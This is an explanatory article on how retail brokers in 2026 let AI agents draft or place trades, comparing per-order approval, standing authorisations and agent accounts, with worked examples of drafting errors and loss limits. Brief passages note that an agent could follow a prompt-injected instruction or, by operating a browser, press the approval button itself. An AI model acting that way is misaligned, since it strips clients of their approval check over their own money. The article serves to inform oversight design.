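# Human approval and oversight of AI-generated trades in brokerage and trading systems

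## From an AI-drafted instruction to an executed trade

People buy and sell shares on their own account through a broker, a firm licensed to carry out trades for clients and, usually, to hold their cash and securities. When a client (the account owner) wants to sell, the broker sends the order to a trading venue, which is an exchange or another system that matches buyers with sellers. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price, so the client can be fairly sure of the trade but not of the price. A limit order sets the worst price the client will accept, so the trade may never happen.

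In 2026, several retail brokers began letting clients hand part of this work to an AI agent. An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading an account or sending an order. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts between January and June, and that such products hardly existed a year earlier. Depending on the broker and the settings, a person may confirm every trade an agent proposes, or may first learn of a trade from a phone notification after it has gone through.

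An instruction is a proposed trade that an AI agent has written but nobody has yet submitted to the market. It becomes an order when the broker accepts it for execution. Most human checks on AI trading happen after the agent writes the instruction and before the broker accepts it.

### How an agent reaches an account

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in late 2024. A broker that adopts it runs a server that offers "tools", which are named functions that each do one job, such as returning a list of holdings. The AI application gives the language model the list of tools. The model picks one and fills in the details, and the broker's server runs it and returns the result. The broker builds the server once and can then accept whichever model the client prefers. Interactive Brokers (2026), a large US broker,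 announced on 28 July that clients could connect nearly any AI application they already used. It had previously accepted only ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, through those products' own app marketplaces.

An agent working through the menu of tools can do only what those tools allow. Chmiel notes that none of the launches let an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money.

MCP does not make human approval mandatory. In the specification of 28 July 2026, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the language model can find and call them without being told to (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification warns that there "should" always be a human able to deny a call, but "should" is weaker than "must" in a technical standard, and the specification requires no particular approval screen. The broker, the maker of the AI application and the client therefore decide whether anyone sees a trade before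 it happens.

Clients can first refuse AI access when connecting an AI application to their brokerage account. At Interactive Brokers, they find the broker in the application's directory, log in with their usual credentials, read the disclosures and approve the link (Praissman, 2026, *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*). Some brokers also let clients limit what the AI can do. ThinkMarkets clients set "scopes", permissions that determine whether it may execute orders (Finance Magnates, *ThinkMarkets Launches MCP Server*).

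### One request, step by step

A hypothetical account is worth $100,000, with $20,000 in cash and $80,000 in shares. The largest holding is 90 shares priced at $200 each, for a total of $18,000, or 18% of the account. The client types, "Trim my largest holding to 10% of the account."

The agent starts by collecting data. Anthropic's directory page for the broker's connector, *Interactive Brokers (IBKR)*, lists ten tools, and this request needs perhaps four of them: get_account_positions for the holdings, get_account_balances for the cash, search_contracts to identify the right security and get_price_snapshot for the latest price. An AI application can ask the client's permission before each call, and the job ends if the client refuses. The broker's server can also reject a call, for instance if the client has withdrawn access.

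The next step is to calculate the number of shares to sell, which is (H − tV) / P, where H is the value of the holding, V is the value of the whole account, t is the target fraction of the account and P is the share price. In this example, that is (18,000 − 10,000) / 200, or 40 shares. The sale turns shares into cash, so V stays the same apart from fees.

But "the account" could also mean only the invested money, without the cash. Each share sold then shrinks the total as well as the holding, and the amount to sell becomes (H − tS) / (1 − t), where S is the $80,000 in shares. That comes to about $11,111, or 56 shares after rounding up. Both readings are reasonable, but the second sells 40% more stock. A sample prompt on Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* avoids this ambiguity by setting the target for reduced positions at 10% of "net liquidation value", which is roughly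 what the account would fetch if the client sold everything in it. The agent must also decide details the client never mentioned, such as whether to use a market or a limit order.

Suppose the assistant drafts an instruction to sell 40 shares at a limit of $200, good for today only. How the client approves it varies by broker. Under Interactive Brokers' standard connection, the instruction waits on a review screen until the client submits it. Questrade, a Canadian broker, asks the client to approve it in the broker's phone app. With the connector released in September by the trading software supplier Leverate (2026), the assistant restates the instrument, size, price and margin effect, and the trader approves the instruction inside the AI application.

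The reliability of an approval step depends on which system enforces it. When the broker's own system requires the approval, known as broker-enforced approval, an agent cannot bypass it by failing to ask. An approval step inside the AI application is only as dependable as that application. A standing authorisation, in which the client gives permission once for the agent to trade within stated limits, removes this step.

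Once the broker has accepted the order, its software runs pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They can establish whether the client owns 40 shares, whether the account may trade the product, and whether the size or price looks out of range. Interactive Brokers also limits which products an agent can trade and slows its order submissions. These checks cannot catch an AI's misreading of the client's instruction, so an order for 56 shares would pass as easily as one for 40. The broker states that it does not review the output of any AI platform, so nobody there compares the number with what the client typed.

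The order then goes to the venue. A market order in a heavily traded share usually fills in well under a second, too fast for anyone to step in. The limit order in the example may wait if buyers are offering only $199.90, or it may fill in part, with 25 shares sold and 15 left over. The client can cancel any unfilled shares before the close, when the order expires. At Interactive Brokers, revoking an AI platform's access does not automatically cancel pending or partially filled orders, so a client who wants to stop them as well has to cancel them separately.

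The last step is the notification, which reaches the client after the trade has executed and can no longer be stopped. When Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its agent accounts in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that every transaction by an agent would trigger a push notification and appear in an activity log. A client who wanted to sell 40 shares and finds that the agent sold 56 can buy 16 back at the current price.

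### Why an agent's orders are harder to predict than an algorithm's

Computers placed trades for decades before language models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides this history into three generations: programs that automated rules, such as splitting a large order into small ones; machine-learning models that automated predictions and left people to act on them; and agents that handle every step from gathering information to acting. In a rule-based version of the trimming request, a programmer would fix the meaning of "account" in advance, and the program would apply the formula above. The same inputs would always produce the same order, so a tester could run ten years of prices through the program and trace any odd result to a line of code.

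An agent starts from a sentence, chooses which data to fetch and settles ambiguities as it goes. The same sentence may produce a different order tomorrow because language models usually generate text with some randomness, the earlier conversation was different, or the AI company has updated the model. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual validation methods are less reliable for systems that adapt as they run, since past behaviour is a weaker guide to their next decision. This applies most strongly to systems that keep learning while they trade, and less to agents running on a fixed model.

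The choice of model also matters a good deal. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a trial in which ten AI agents began trading in April 2026 with $100,000 each, the same tools, leverage settings and live data, and no prescribed strategy. After six weeks, their returns had drifted well apart. Because the trial compared different models, it does not show how much one model would vary if given the same task twice. But the difference between models is already a difficulty for a broker that accepts almost any model a client brings. Software can check whether an agent's order falls within the limits, but checking whether the order is what the client meant generally takes a person.

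### What the people do

A person can have four different jobs here. The first is to set the mandate, which covers how much money the agent may use, in which products, and for what purpose. A mandate can be as short as "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis," one of the sample prompts for Interactive Brokers' autonomous service. The second job is to approve each order before it goes to market. The third is to watch the agent at work and intervene by cancelling a waiting order or cutting the connection. The fourth is to review afterwards what happened and why. The client can do all four, but the firm's staff may share in some of them. When it launched its agent accounts, Robinhood (2026) promised that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can see what the client asked for and what the agent did.

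These jobs match two terms from the wider debate about automation. A "human in the loop" approves each order, while a "human on the loop" watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep or in a meeting, the first arrangement prevents the trade and the second lets it go ahead. Since many orders fill immediately, a person on the loop will often be too late to stop the first bad trade and can only hope to prevent the next.

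People use the terms for human oversight loosely, which causes some confusion. When Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its Claude connection on 1 June, it called the design "human-in-the-middle", meaning that the client approves every order. The MCP specification calls for a human "in the loop" with the ability to deny a call, which is weaker than a duty to approve it. Neither phrase covers setting a mandate and reviewing trades afterwards, although these may be most of what the client does in an account where the agent trades alone.

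A client can also easily switch from reviewing trades before they are placed to letting the agent trade without approval. Robinhood tells clients in *Trading with your agent* that they can review what the agent is about to do, but that it can place trades without confirmation if they have asked it to act without approval.

### Three levels of access

Chmiel sorts the launches of early 2026 into read-only, human-approved and autonomous tiers. Gong's notation helps show how they differ. An agent produces a "decision object" D, which here is the proposal to sell 40 shares. The action that reaches the market is q = Λ(D; A, S), where A is how far the agent may act without a human, S is the capacity of others to observe and control it, and Λ stands for all the approvals and limits between D and q. The same D from the same model could therefore lead to quite different outcomes in two clients' accounts.

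IG Australia is the clearest case of read-only access. In late May 2026 it connected ChatGPT to its accounts for contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay out the change in an asset's price without the client owning the asset. According to IG's *Your trades, inside your AI*, the AI can see live prices, open positions, working orders, margin, transaction history, watchlists and how other IG clients are positioned. It cannot see payment details or identity documents, and it cannot place a trade, amend an order or change a setting. *IG launches ChatGPT assistant for CFD trading clients* (Bacudo, 2026) confirms that execution stays on IG's own platform. If a client asked to trim a position, the AI could work out the size of the trade, but it could not send the instruction to IG, so the client would have to enter the trade by hand. An error in the AI's figure can still reach the market if the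 client copies it.

Under human-approved access, the agent writes the instruction and the client submits it. Interactive Brokers works this way, which is why Chmiel (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, placed it between IG and Robinhood in June. Under autonomous access, the client does not approve each order, and the agent is usually confined to an agent account, a separately funded account or partition that caps what it can trade with. Robinhood's May 2026 accounts allowed autonomous access from the start.

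The tiers describe settings more than firms, and those settings have changed quickly. In August 2026 Interactive Brokers still promised in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that "Instructions never become orders automatically." On 21 October Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to submit trades on criteria the clients define. The promise now holds only for its standard connection. Robinhood's newer agents span two tiers in one product. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported on 1 October that customers would approve each order by default but could choose to let the agent trade alone.

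A tier also applies only to agents that use the connection the broker built. Some agents instead operate a web browser, clicking through pages as a person would. Interactive Brokers warns clients that linking one of these agents gives it full control of the account, "without any controls or limits".

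## Client approval of each order

Per-order approval requires a person to confirm each instruction before it becomes an order. A broker can enforce this in its own system or rely on the agent to show the client a preview and wait for a reply. The client may see a similar summary either way, so the difference is easy to miss.

### Review & Approve at Interactive Brokers

Interactive Brokers has enforced approval in its own system since it launched its Claude connection on 1 June 2026. It now calls this "Review & Approve" mode, which distinguishes it from the autonomous trading it added in October.

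When a client connects an AI application, the AI company never receives the client's brokerage password. Each authorisation covers a single account, according to Inskip's (2026) *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, a hands-on comparison for the review site StockBrokers.com. Claude's desktop application lets the client choose, for each action that involves the account, whether to always allow it, require permission each time, or reject it. These settings belong to the AI application, so a client who allows everything still has to go through the broker's approval step before a trade.

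The client then asks for a trade in plain language, and the agent drafts an instruction. At launch, Interactive Brokers accepted only drafts of market or limit orders for shares and exchange-traded funds, and promised to add other asset classes within a week. The draft appears in an AI Instructions tab on the Orders and Trades page, separate from the client's working orders (those the broker has accepted but not yet filled). The client can open the tab on the broker's website, phone apps or desktop software.

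Inskip tried this with an options trade on USO, a fund that tracks the price of oil. USO stood at $127.66, and Inskip told Claude to expect $140 within two weeks. Inskip asked for a bull call spread, a pair of options that pays off, up to a cap, if the price rises. The draft appeared in the tab, labeled as coming from Claude and set to expire in seven days, with buttons for "Reject" and "Review and Submit". "Review and Submit" opens an ordinary order ticket, where the client can change the terms before submitting the trade.

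Interactive Brokers tells clients that an instruction may not be accurate "or reflect what you wish to do". It makes them responsible for reviewing the instruction carefully, editing it if necessary and deciding whether to turn it into an order. In one of its sample prompts, which could serve as a checklist, the client asks the AI to show the account, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, limit price, estimated value and available cash before creating the instruction.

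Those are sensible things to check, but the AI writes that summary itself, and an agent that got the quantity wrong may well repeat the error there. The order ticket is more reliable because it holds the terms the broker will act on. In Inskip's test, the two differed slightly. Claude quoted about $2.79 for the spread it chose and based its figures on that price, but it set the limit at $2.80. The difference is $1 on a standard contract covering 100 shares, but a client who read only the chat would have approved a price that the analysis had not used.

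### Checking a draft

Suppose a $50,000 account includes 180 shares of one company at $50 each. The holding is worth $9,000, or 18% of the account, and the client asks the agent to cut it to 10%.

The target is $5,000, so the client needs to sell $4,000 of stock. At $50 a share, that is 80 shares, which leaves 100. The table compares this order with two mistaken drafts an agent could produce.

| Draft | Terms on the ticket | Value at the limit price | Result if the client submits it |
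|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sell 80 shares, limit $50 | $4,000 | 100 shares left, 10% of the account |
| Wrong quantity | Sell 100 shares, limit $50 | $5,000 | 80 shares left, 8% of the account |
| Stale price | Sell 80 shares, limit $53 | $4,240 | No sale unless the price rises 6%; holding stays at 18% |

In the second draft, the agent has confused the amount to keep with the amount to sell. The mistake is easy to miss because the client expects to see $5,000 somewhere, and nothing on the ticket looks odd by itself. To find it, the client has to look up the current holding, subtract 100 shares from 180, and work out that the remaining $4,000 is only 8% of the account. A screen that showed the holding before and after the trade would spare the client these steps.

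In the third draft, the quantity is right, but the agent has set the limit at yesterday's closing price of $53. The client can catch the error by comparing the limit with the live quote of $50. If they miss it, the order will sit unfilled, and they may assume the trade went through because they remember approving it.

A stale limit price can also be too low. A sell order with a limit of $47 would normally fill at once at close to $50. But if the share price fell suddenly, the client could receive as little as $47 a share, which is $240 less on 80 shares than at $50.

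A correct draft can become outdated before the client approves it. Suppose the client opens it five days later, when the shares have risen to $55 and the rest of the account has not changed. The holding is now worth $9,900 in an account worth $50,900. Cutting it to 10% would require selling 87 or 88 shares, and selling the original 80 would leave it at 10.8%. The draft expires after seven days, but a share price can change a lot in that time.

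Some mistakes don't show on the order ticket. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates for Inskip's spread partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost". Inskip worked out that the extra week was actually a disadvantage. If USO reached $140 on 13 August, the chosen spread, expiring on 21 August, would be worth about $6.30, while the one expiring on 14 August would be worth about $8.30, a difference of roughly $200 per contract. A ticket can show the correct expiry date and price without revealing this problem, so the client would have to question the strategy itself. Whether people reliably notice errors that the screen does reveal is a separate question.

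### Approval the broker enforces, and previews the agent shows

Scalable Capital, an investment platform and bank based in Munich, opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Clients must approve trades and savings plans before they go through (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). Alexander Seipp, the company's chief product officer, said that clients start in the AI assistant and finish in Scalable's own banking system. Seipp also said that the connection follows the same core security rules as Scalable's existing apps, including strong customer authentication, the European requirement for at least two independent proofs of identity.

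This is close to the Interactive Brokers design. Unlike a single trade, a savings plan invests money at regular intervals, so one approval can authorise a series of purchases at prices not yet known.

Webull, a US-based retail broker, treats agents that use the server it hosts differently from those that connect through software on the client's own computer. The documentation for the hosted server lists seven tools for drafting trades in shares, single options, option strategies, futures, cryptocurrency, event contracts and algorithmic orders. Each tool creates an instruction that "requires confirmation in Webull APP / Desktop". The agent can check which instructions are waiting and revoke them, but the list includes no tool for placing an order directly, so an agent using this server cannot skip the approval step by mistake.

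Sources date the change slightly differently. Webull's *Change Logs* (2026) list the new tools under 16 September, while Inskip says the hosted server has required confirmation since 29 September. The log entry describes a documentation update, so clients may have received the feature later.

The local server gives the agent more power. Webull's guide for Singapore lists placing, modifying and cancelling orders among the things a client can do through an AI assistant. One of the sample requests Webull publishes with the software is a plain order to sell 50 Tesla shares at the market price. Another asks for a preview of a Microsoft order before the agent places it. The client can therefore request a preview, and Inskip confirms that Webull recommends previews on local connections but does not enforce them. Inskip also confirms that Webull's command-line tool and add-on "skills" for agents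 allow direct orders.

The local server starts with limits of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, but the mistaken 100-share sale in the example above would easily pass both.

*Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026*, a guide from the consumer comparison site Finder, states that every Webull order requires manual confirmation. Webull's documents support this only for the hosted server. Someone who relied on the guide and installed the local server would wrongly expect to be asked to confirm each order.

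A broker can also require a preview of each order without requiring human approval. At tastytrade, a US broker, an agent must do a dry run of an order before submitting it. The dry run produces a token that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so an agent cannot preview a sale of one share and then submit a sale of 1,000.

But the agent both obtains and uses the token, so it can complete both steps unattended. Inskip notes that tastytrade says in its own documentation that this is not human approval. The token protects the client against an order that changes between preview and submission, but not against one that was wrong from the start. The dry run also does not apply to cancellations, so an agent could cancel a protective stop order, which sells a holding if its price falls to a set level, and leave the client exposed to a larger loss.

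Public, another US retail broker, supports two kinds of AI agent. Outside agents connected to its MCP server can use a "preflight" check that prices an order before submission, but Inskip reports that they can also place orders directly. With the agents built into Public's own service, the client describes a strategy in plain English, Public's AI turns it into a workflow, and the client reviews that workflow before it goes live. One of Public's examples buys a fixed dollar amount of bitcoin whenever the price dips below a moving average, the average price over a recent period.

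After that first approval, Public does not warn the client before a transaction or wait for confirmation. In the bitcoin example, the client has agreed to the size of each purchase but cannot know how many there will be, when they will happen or at what price. This is a standing authorisation, even though the client reviews and approves something at the start.

In Inskip's comparison, TradeStation enforces confirmation on every order, although it publishes little about its safety design, whereas Moomoo lets the client decide whether an agent needs approval. All seven brokers with their own MCP servers changed what they offered between 31 July and 2 November 2026, so even a recent comparison may be out of date.

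### Robinhood's previews and Trade Approvals

When it opened accounts to outside agents on 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", without defining the phrase. In the same announcement, it offered clients a setting to approve every purchase an agent made with a Robinhood credit card, but no such setting for trades.

In Robinhood's early list of tools, review_equity_order simulated an order and returned any warnings, and a separate tool, place_equity_order, placed it. Tastytrade's token makes an agent preview an order before placing it, but Robinhood did not describe any rule that did the same, so its preview was not a firm control.

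Robinhood has since added a setting called Trade Approvals. When the client turns it on, Robinhood enforces approval by allowing the agent only to propose trades, which the client then places in the Robinhood app. When the client turns it off, the agent can trade alone, although Inskip notes that certain trades may still need approval.

Whether the approval setting is on by default depends on which kind of agent the client uses. For Robinhood Agents, which are built into the app, Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that the setting appears during setup and "defaults to on". Clients can change it at any time. For outside agents connected through MCP, Inskip found on 2 November that the setting was off by default and that Robinhood was still rolling it out. A Finder guide also says that some customers with outside agents do not have it yet.

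Other descriptions do not clearly distinguish the built-in agents from outside ones. PYMNTS reported on 1 October that customers approve each order by default. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page that promotes both kinds of agent, also describes approvals as "turned on by default". Both statements are accurate for the built-in agents, but they could mislead the many people who connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. Robinhood said on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts. The built-in agents were still "coming soon" then, so nearly all of those customers must have opened their accounts to use an outside agent.

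Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is a contract for employees testing a pre-release version of the built-in agent. It says that turning approvals on prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. It also warns that with approvals off, testers may not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear when a person places a trade. The terms for customers may differ, but both points follow from how the approval setting works.

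### What a click proves

When a client presses the submit button, the broker gets a record that someone using the client's login agreed to stated terms, such as selling 100 shares at $50 or better. The record does not show that the person read those terms, compared them with the original request, or understood the trade. In the worked example, the client's click on the mistaken 100-share draft would look just like a click on the correct one. The broker's contract may still hold the client responsible for either order.

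The click gives the client a chance to stop a bad trade. Under Interactive Brokers' standard connection, an agent cannot send an order to the market without the client's approval, even if it has misread a request or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. Inskip ranked the broker first partly because of this step, preferring that a mistake result in "a deleted draft instead of a filled order". But Inskip also described the benefit as a chance to catch a bad order, with no guarantee that the client will.

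All of this assumes that a person gives the approval. An agent that operates the client's web browser may be able to open the AI Instructions tab and press "Review and Submit" itself, and the broker's system might not be able to distinguish this from the client's own approval. Interactive Brokers' warning about the full control such agents gain applies here too. Its approval step protects the client only while the agent has no access to the approval screen.

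## Accounts in which an agent trades without approval of each order

A client who gives a standing authorisation still makes a decision, but earlier and in more general terms, by setting a mandate. A full mandate sets the strategy, the money, the permitted products and how long the permission lasts.

Brokers can enforce limits on money and products because their software can check every order against them, but enforcing a strategy is much harder. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample request to buy $100 of a share "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". The wording leaves open whether the agent should buy once that day or again at every check while the price is still down. An agent that checks hourly could buy six times before the market closes.

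The request also doesn't limit total spending. If the share falls 2% a day for 20 trading days and the agent buys once a day at the close, the client will have spent $2,000 on shares worth about $1,660, even though each order was for the amount the client asked for.

Robinhood and Interactive Brokers both explain how to withdraw an agent's access, but their guides don't mention an automatic expiry date. A client who wants the agent to stop after three months has to either write the end date into the mandate and rely on the agent to follow it, or remember to disconnect the agent.

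### Agent accounts at Robinhood and eToro

Robinhood's May 2026 account for outside agents is self-directed and counts toward the limit of ten individual investing accounts per customer. The customer opens it by connecting an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT from a desktop computer and following Robinhood's setup screens.

According to MarketBeat's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading*, a Robinhood executive named Verma told an investor conference that the first version of the product was for developers and people already comfortable with AI tools. Verma said some early users had asked for a specific stock trade, while others had screened companies by growth and earnings or built portfolios to match their risk tolerance.

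Robinhood lets an agent connected this way see all of the client's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists, but place trades only in the agent account. An agent with access to the main portfolio can avoid buying more of a share the client already owns too much of. But a client who deposits $500 as an experiment also lets the AI company see everything else they hold at Robinhood. Robinhood warns that this data leaves its security environment and comes under the AI provider's terms.

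At launch, agents could only buy shares and later sell them, and could not bet on a fall in price. Robinhood said that options, cryptocurrency, event contracts and futures would follow as the product moved out of its test phase. Futures would change the risk most, because a small deposit can control a much larger position.

The built-in Robinhood Agents, announced on 29 September, remove most of the technical work. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for Fortune magazine. The customer names the agent, chooses one of three models made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and types a request, such as buying $200 of Ford stock. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and it can trade on its own once they turn off Trade Approvals.

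Robinhood has also designed repeating tasks called "Loops", which its product page lists as "coming soon". A Loop might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight.

Running an agent can cost money even when it doesn't trade. Roberts reports that Robinhood planned to offer the cheapest of the three models, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of 2026. Otherwise, it would charge by the token, the small unit of text AI companies bill by. Its executives expected the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but an agent that reads news all night uses far more tokens than one that makes a single purchase of Ford shares.

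Customers with either kind of agent can follow it in the Robinhood app, which shows the account's profit or loss alongside the notifications and activity log. These show what the agent did, but to judge whether it should have made a trade, customers have to compare the trade with the mandate. A notification of a mistaken trade may look like any other, and an agent that rebalances 20 holdings could trigger 20 notifications within a few minutes.

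In the latest adoption figure, from late September, Robinhood reported at least 150,000 customers with agent accounts, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers. The figure does not show how much money those accounts held or how many customers let the agent trade without approval. Roberts adds that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day for each of 150,000 accounts, so the count probably includes requests for prices and account data as well as trades.

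eToro, a trading platform known for letting clients copy other investors, calls its version Agent Portfolios. Chmiel includes eToro among the firms with agent products by June 2026, and Roberts reports that its users connect their own agents through MCP, as Robinhood's first customers did. Before setting up an Agent Portfolio, a client should check whether its money is fully separate from the rest of their balance. They should also check whether the agent can use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money deposited. eToro offers leveraged CFDs in many countries, so the answer could matter more than the size of the deposit.

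### Interactive Brokers' AI Partition

In Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading service, announced in October 2026, an agent watches the market and compares what it finds with the client's plain-language instructions, according to *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026). The agent works inside an "AI Partition", a section of the client's account with its own cash.

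Interactive Brokers already offered partitions for human professionals. A client can hand part of an account to an adviser or outside broker, transfer cash or existing holdings into it, and keep trading the rest. According to Interactive Brokers' *Account Partitions*, the partition inherits the client's trading permissions, except any that the professional is not entitled to use.

The AI version is stricter. It accepts only cash, up to a limit, and the agent can trade only eligible shares and options on shares. Interactive Brokers does not allow the agent to trade on margin (with borrowed money) or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). It also bars fractional shares, penny stocks and Canadian stocks.

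The cash-only rule limits some of the broker's own sample mandates. In one, the agent sells call options every Monday against the client's blocks of 100 shares. Each option gives its buyer the right to purchase the shares at about 5% above the market price, and the client earns a fee for it. But clients cannot transfer shares into the partition, so the agent would first have to buy some there. At $200 a share, a block of 100 costs $20,000. A client who already owned 100 shares in the main account would then have twice the exposure to that company.

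Every order must also expire at the end of the day, so the agent has to enter a new protective stop order each morning. If the AI application is down or the client's subscription has run out, the holding loses that protection.

Interactive Brokers allows autonomous trading only in individual accounts without margin. It excludes joint, retirement, adviser-managed and organisational accounts, as well as its Lite accounts. It plans to offer autonomous trading through its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies. In the UK, it says autonomous trading is "not currently open to new sign-ups".

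### What ten approved trades can show

Before an agent can trade without approval of each order at Interactive Brokers, the client must execute at least ten trades over two weeks in Review & Approve mode. By then, the client has seen how the agent turns requests into orders and may have caught it misreading a request.

But the requirement is a weak test of judgement because it counts trades. A client can meet it by submitting ten drafts unread, but gets no credit for carefully rejecting eight bad ones. The share of drafts that a client corrected or rejected would be more informative, although a low share could mean either that the agent is good or that the client is careless.

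Ten trades are also too few to show that an agent is reliable. If it makes serious mistakes independently in a fraction p of its instructions, the chance of ten correct instructions in a row is (1 − p)^10. An agent that gets one instruction in ten wrong would still get all ten right 35% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, ten correct instructions rule out only error rates above about 26%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 correct instructions in a row.

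Even that calculation assumes later trades resemble the first ten. The published requirement sets no minimum size or variety for those ten, so a client could buy one share of a large company ten times and then give the agent an options strategy. It also doesn't require the client to use the same AI model afterwards. Two weeks may include only one kind of market, such as a steady rise.

Interactive Brokers plans to let clients take an eligibility test instead. A test could show whether they understand stop orders or know what happens to open orders when they disconnect an agent, which approving ten trades cannot. However, a client who took the test could authorise an agent without having seen it draft an order. Requiring both the test and the trades would give the broker better evidence than either alone.

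### Which losses a separate account limits

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. An agent that cannot transfer money out of a brokerage account could still make a similar mistake with the size of a purchase. A separate account limits such mistakes, because an agent with $5,000 in cash and no ability to borrow cannot make a $250,000 purchase.

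How well the cap works depends on leverage. Suppose one client puts $5,000 into a cash-only, long-only partition and the agent buys $5,000 of shares. A second client deposits the same sum in an account that allows 3x leverage, and the agent borrows $10,000 to buy $15,000 of shares. If the shares fall by a fraction f, each client has $5,000 × (1 − Lf) left, where L is the leverage. The table ignores interest and fees.

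| Fall in share price | Cash only | 3x leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4,000 left | $2,000 left |
| 40% | $3,000 left | $1,000 owed |

The second client loses the whole deposit if the shares fall by a third, though the broker would normally sell before then. If the broker requires the client's own money to make up at least 25% of the position's value, it can force a sale after a fall of about 11%, when the client has roughly $3,330 left. The sale limits the loss but also makes it permanent, even if prices recover the next day. If bad news overnight makes the shares open 40% lower, the broker may be unable to sell in time, and the client will owe money.

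The ban on margin and short selling at Interactive Brokers rules out the second client's position, but a cash-only agent can still lose its whole deposit quickly by buying options. For example, it could spend $5,000 on call options that expire on Friday and pay off only if a share rises 5%. If the share price doesn't change, the client loses the full $5,000.

Small losses can add up to a large one without any single trade looking alarming. Suppose an agent sells its whole portfolio and buys a new one every trading day. Each sale and purchase costs 0.1% in fees and the "spread", the gap between buying and selling prices. If share prices don't move at all, a $5,000 account shrinks to about $3,030 after 250 trading days. That is about the same loss as the 40% fall in the table, although no day costs more than $10.

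A $20 monthly subscription to the AI adds $240 a year to the client's costs, or 4.8% of a $5,000 account. The client usually pays it from outside the account, so it doesn't appear in the account's profit or loss.

Tax can push the total loss above the deposit. Robinhood states in its agreement for people testing its built-in agent that any tax consequences are "real and are yours". Suppose a US client's agent turns $5,000 into $9,000 by the end of December through short-term trades, then loses all of it in January. At a tax rate of 24%, the client owes $960 on the first year's gain, on top of the lost $5,000. US individuals generally cannot use a loss on shares to reduce the previous year's tax bill, although it may reduce later ones.

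The client can also undo the cap by adding money. Someone who loses an initial $5,000, then refills the account three times with the same amount and loses it each time, has lost $20,000. A separate account limits only how much the agent can lose before the client decides whether to add more.

### The case for and against autonomy

An agent that needs approval for each order can't trade while its client is asleep or on a plane. Suppose the client owns 50 shares bought at $100 and wants to sell if they fall 15%. The price drops through $85 in the morning and closes at $78. An agent that doesn't need approval might sell at close to $85. A client who sees the draft order that evening and sells the next day at $78 loses about $350 more. The price might instead have recovered by then, but the client chose a rule to avoid guessing.

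An agent can also be more consistent than its client. People often put off selling at a loss or forget to rebalance, but an agent can make these trades on a schedule. It can follow more of the market too. Interactive Brokers advertises monitoring across more than 75,000 shares, options and funds, too many for a private investor to watch.

However, investors don't need AI for the simplest of these tasks. A stop order sells when the price falls to a set level, and many brokers offer automatic monthly purchases. These tools follow the same rule every time, whereas a language model may not. An agent is most useful for tasks that require interpretation, such as reading news or choosing companies that fit a theme, but a clear mandate is also hardest to write for those tasks.

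One of Interactive Brokers' samples reads, "Manage my AI leaders watchlist with the top 10 AI-theme stocks, refreshed weekly." The client hasn't said whether "top" means the largest companies, the fastest-growing or those whose shares have risen most. The client also hasn't said whether the agent should buy all ten stocks, how much to put into each, or whether to sell a stock that falls to eleventh place. If the agent does sell, two stocks that keep swapping tenth and eleventh place could cause a sale and a purchase every week.

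A tighter version might limit the agent to 30 listed companies and have it hold the ten largest by market value, with $500 in each. It could allow changes only once a month, have the agent keep any company still in the top 15, and end on a stated date. The agent would then have much less to decide, and the client could find mistakes more easily by checking the holdings against a ranking.

Even under a good mandate, an account can drift away from what the client wants. The agent might replace one company a week, each time for a plausible reason, and after ten weeks the client could own ten companies they never considered. A client who loses their job or plans to buy a house may also want less risk, but the agent will keep following the old instructions until the client changes them. Approving each order at least gives the client a chance to notice such a mismatch.

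On its *AI Hub* page, Interactive Brokers tells clients, "You make every investment decision," and also offers trades "without confirming each order". The first statement is a fair description when the client has set a precise rule, but a poor one when the agent has chosen which ten companies to buy, even though the law may treat that choice as the client's.

Roberts raises a wider concern that agents might move into or out of the same investment together and make prices more volatile. Robinhood's built-in service offers only three models, so similar requests could well produce similar trades. About 0.5% of Robinhood's customers were using agent accounts in September, so this was still mostly a concern about the future.

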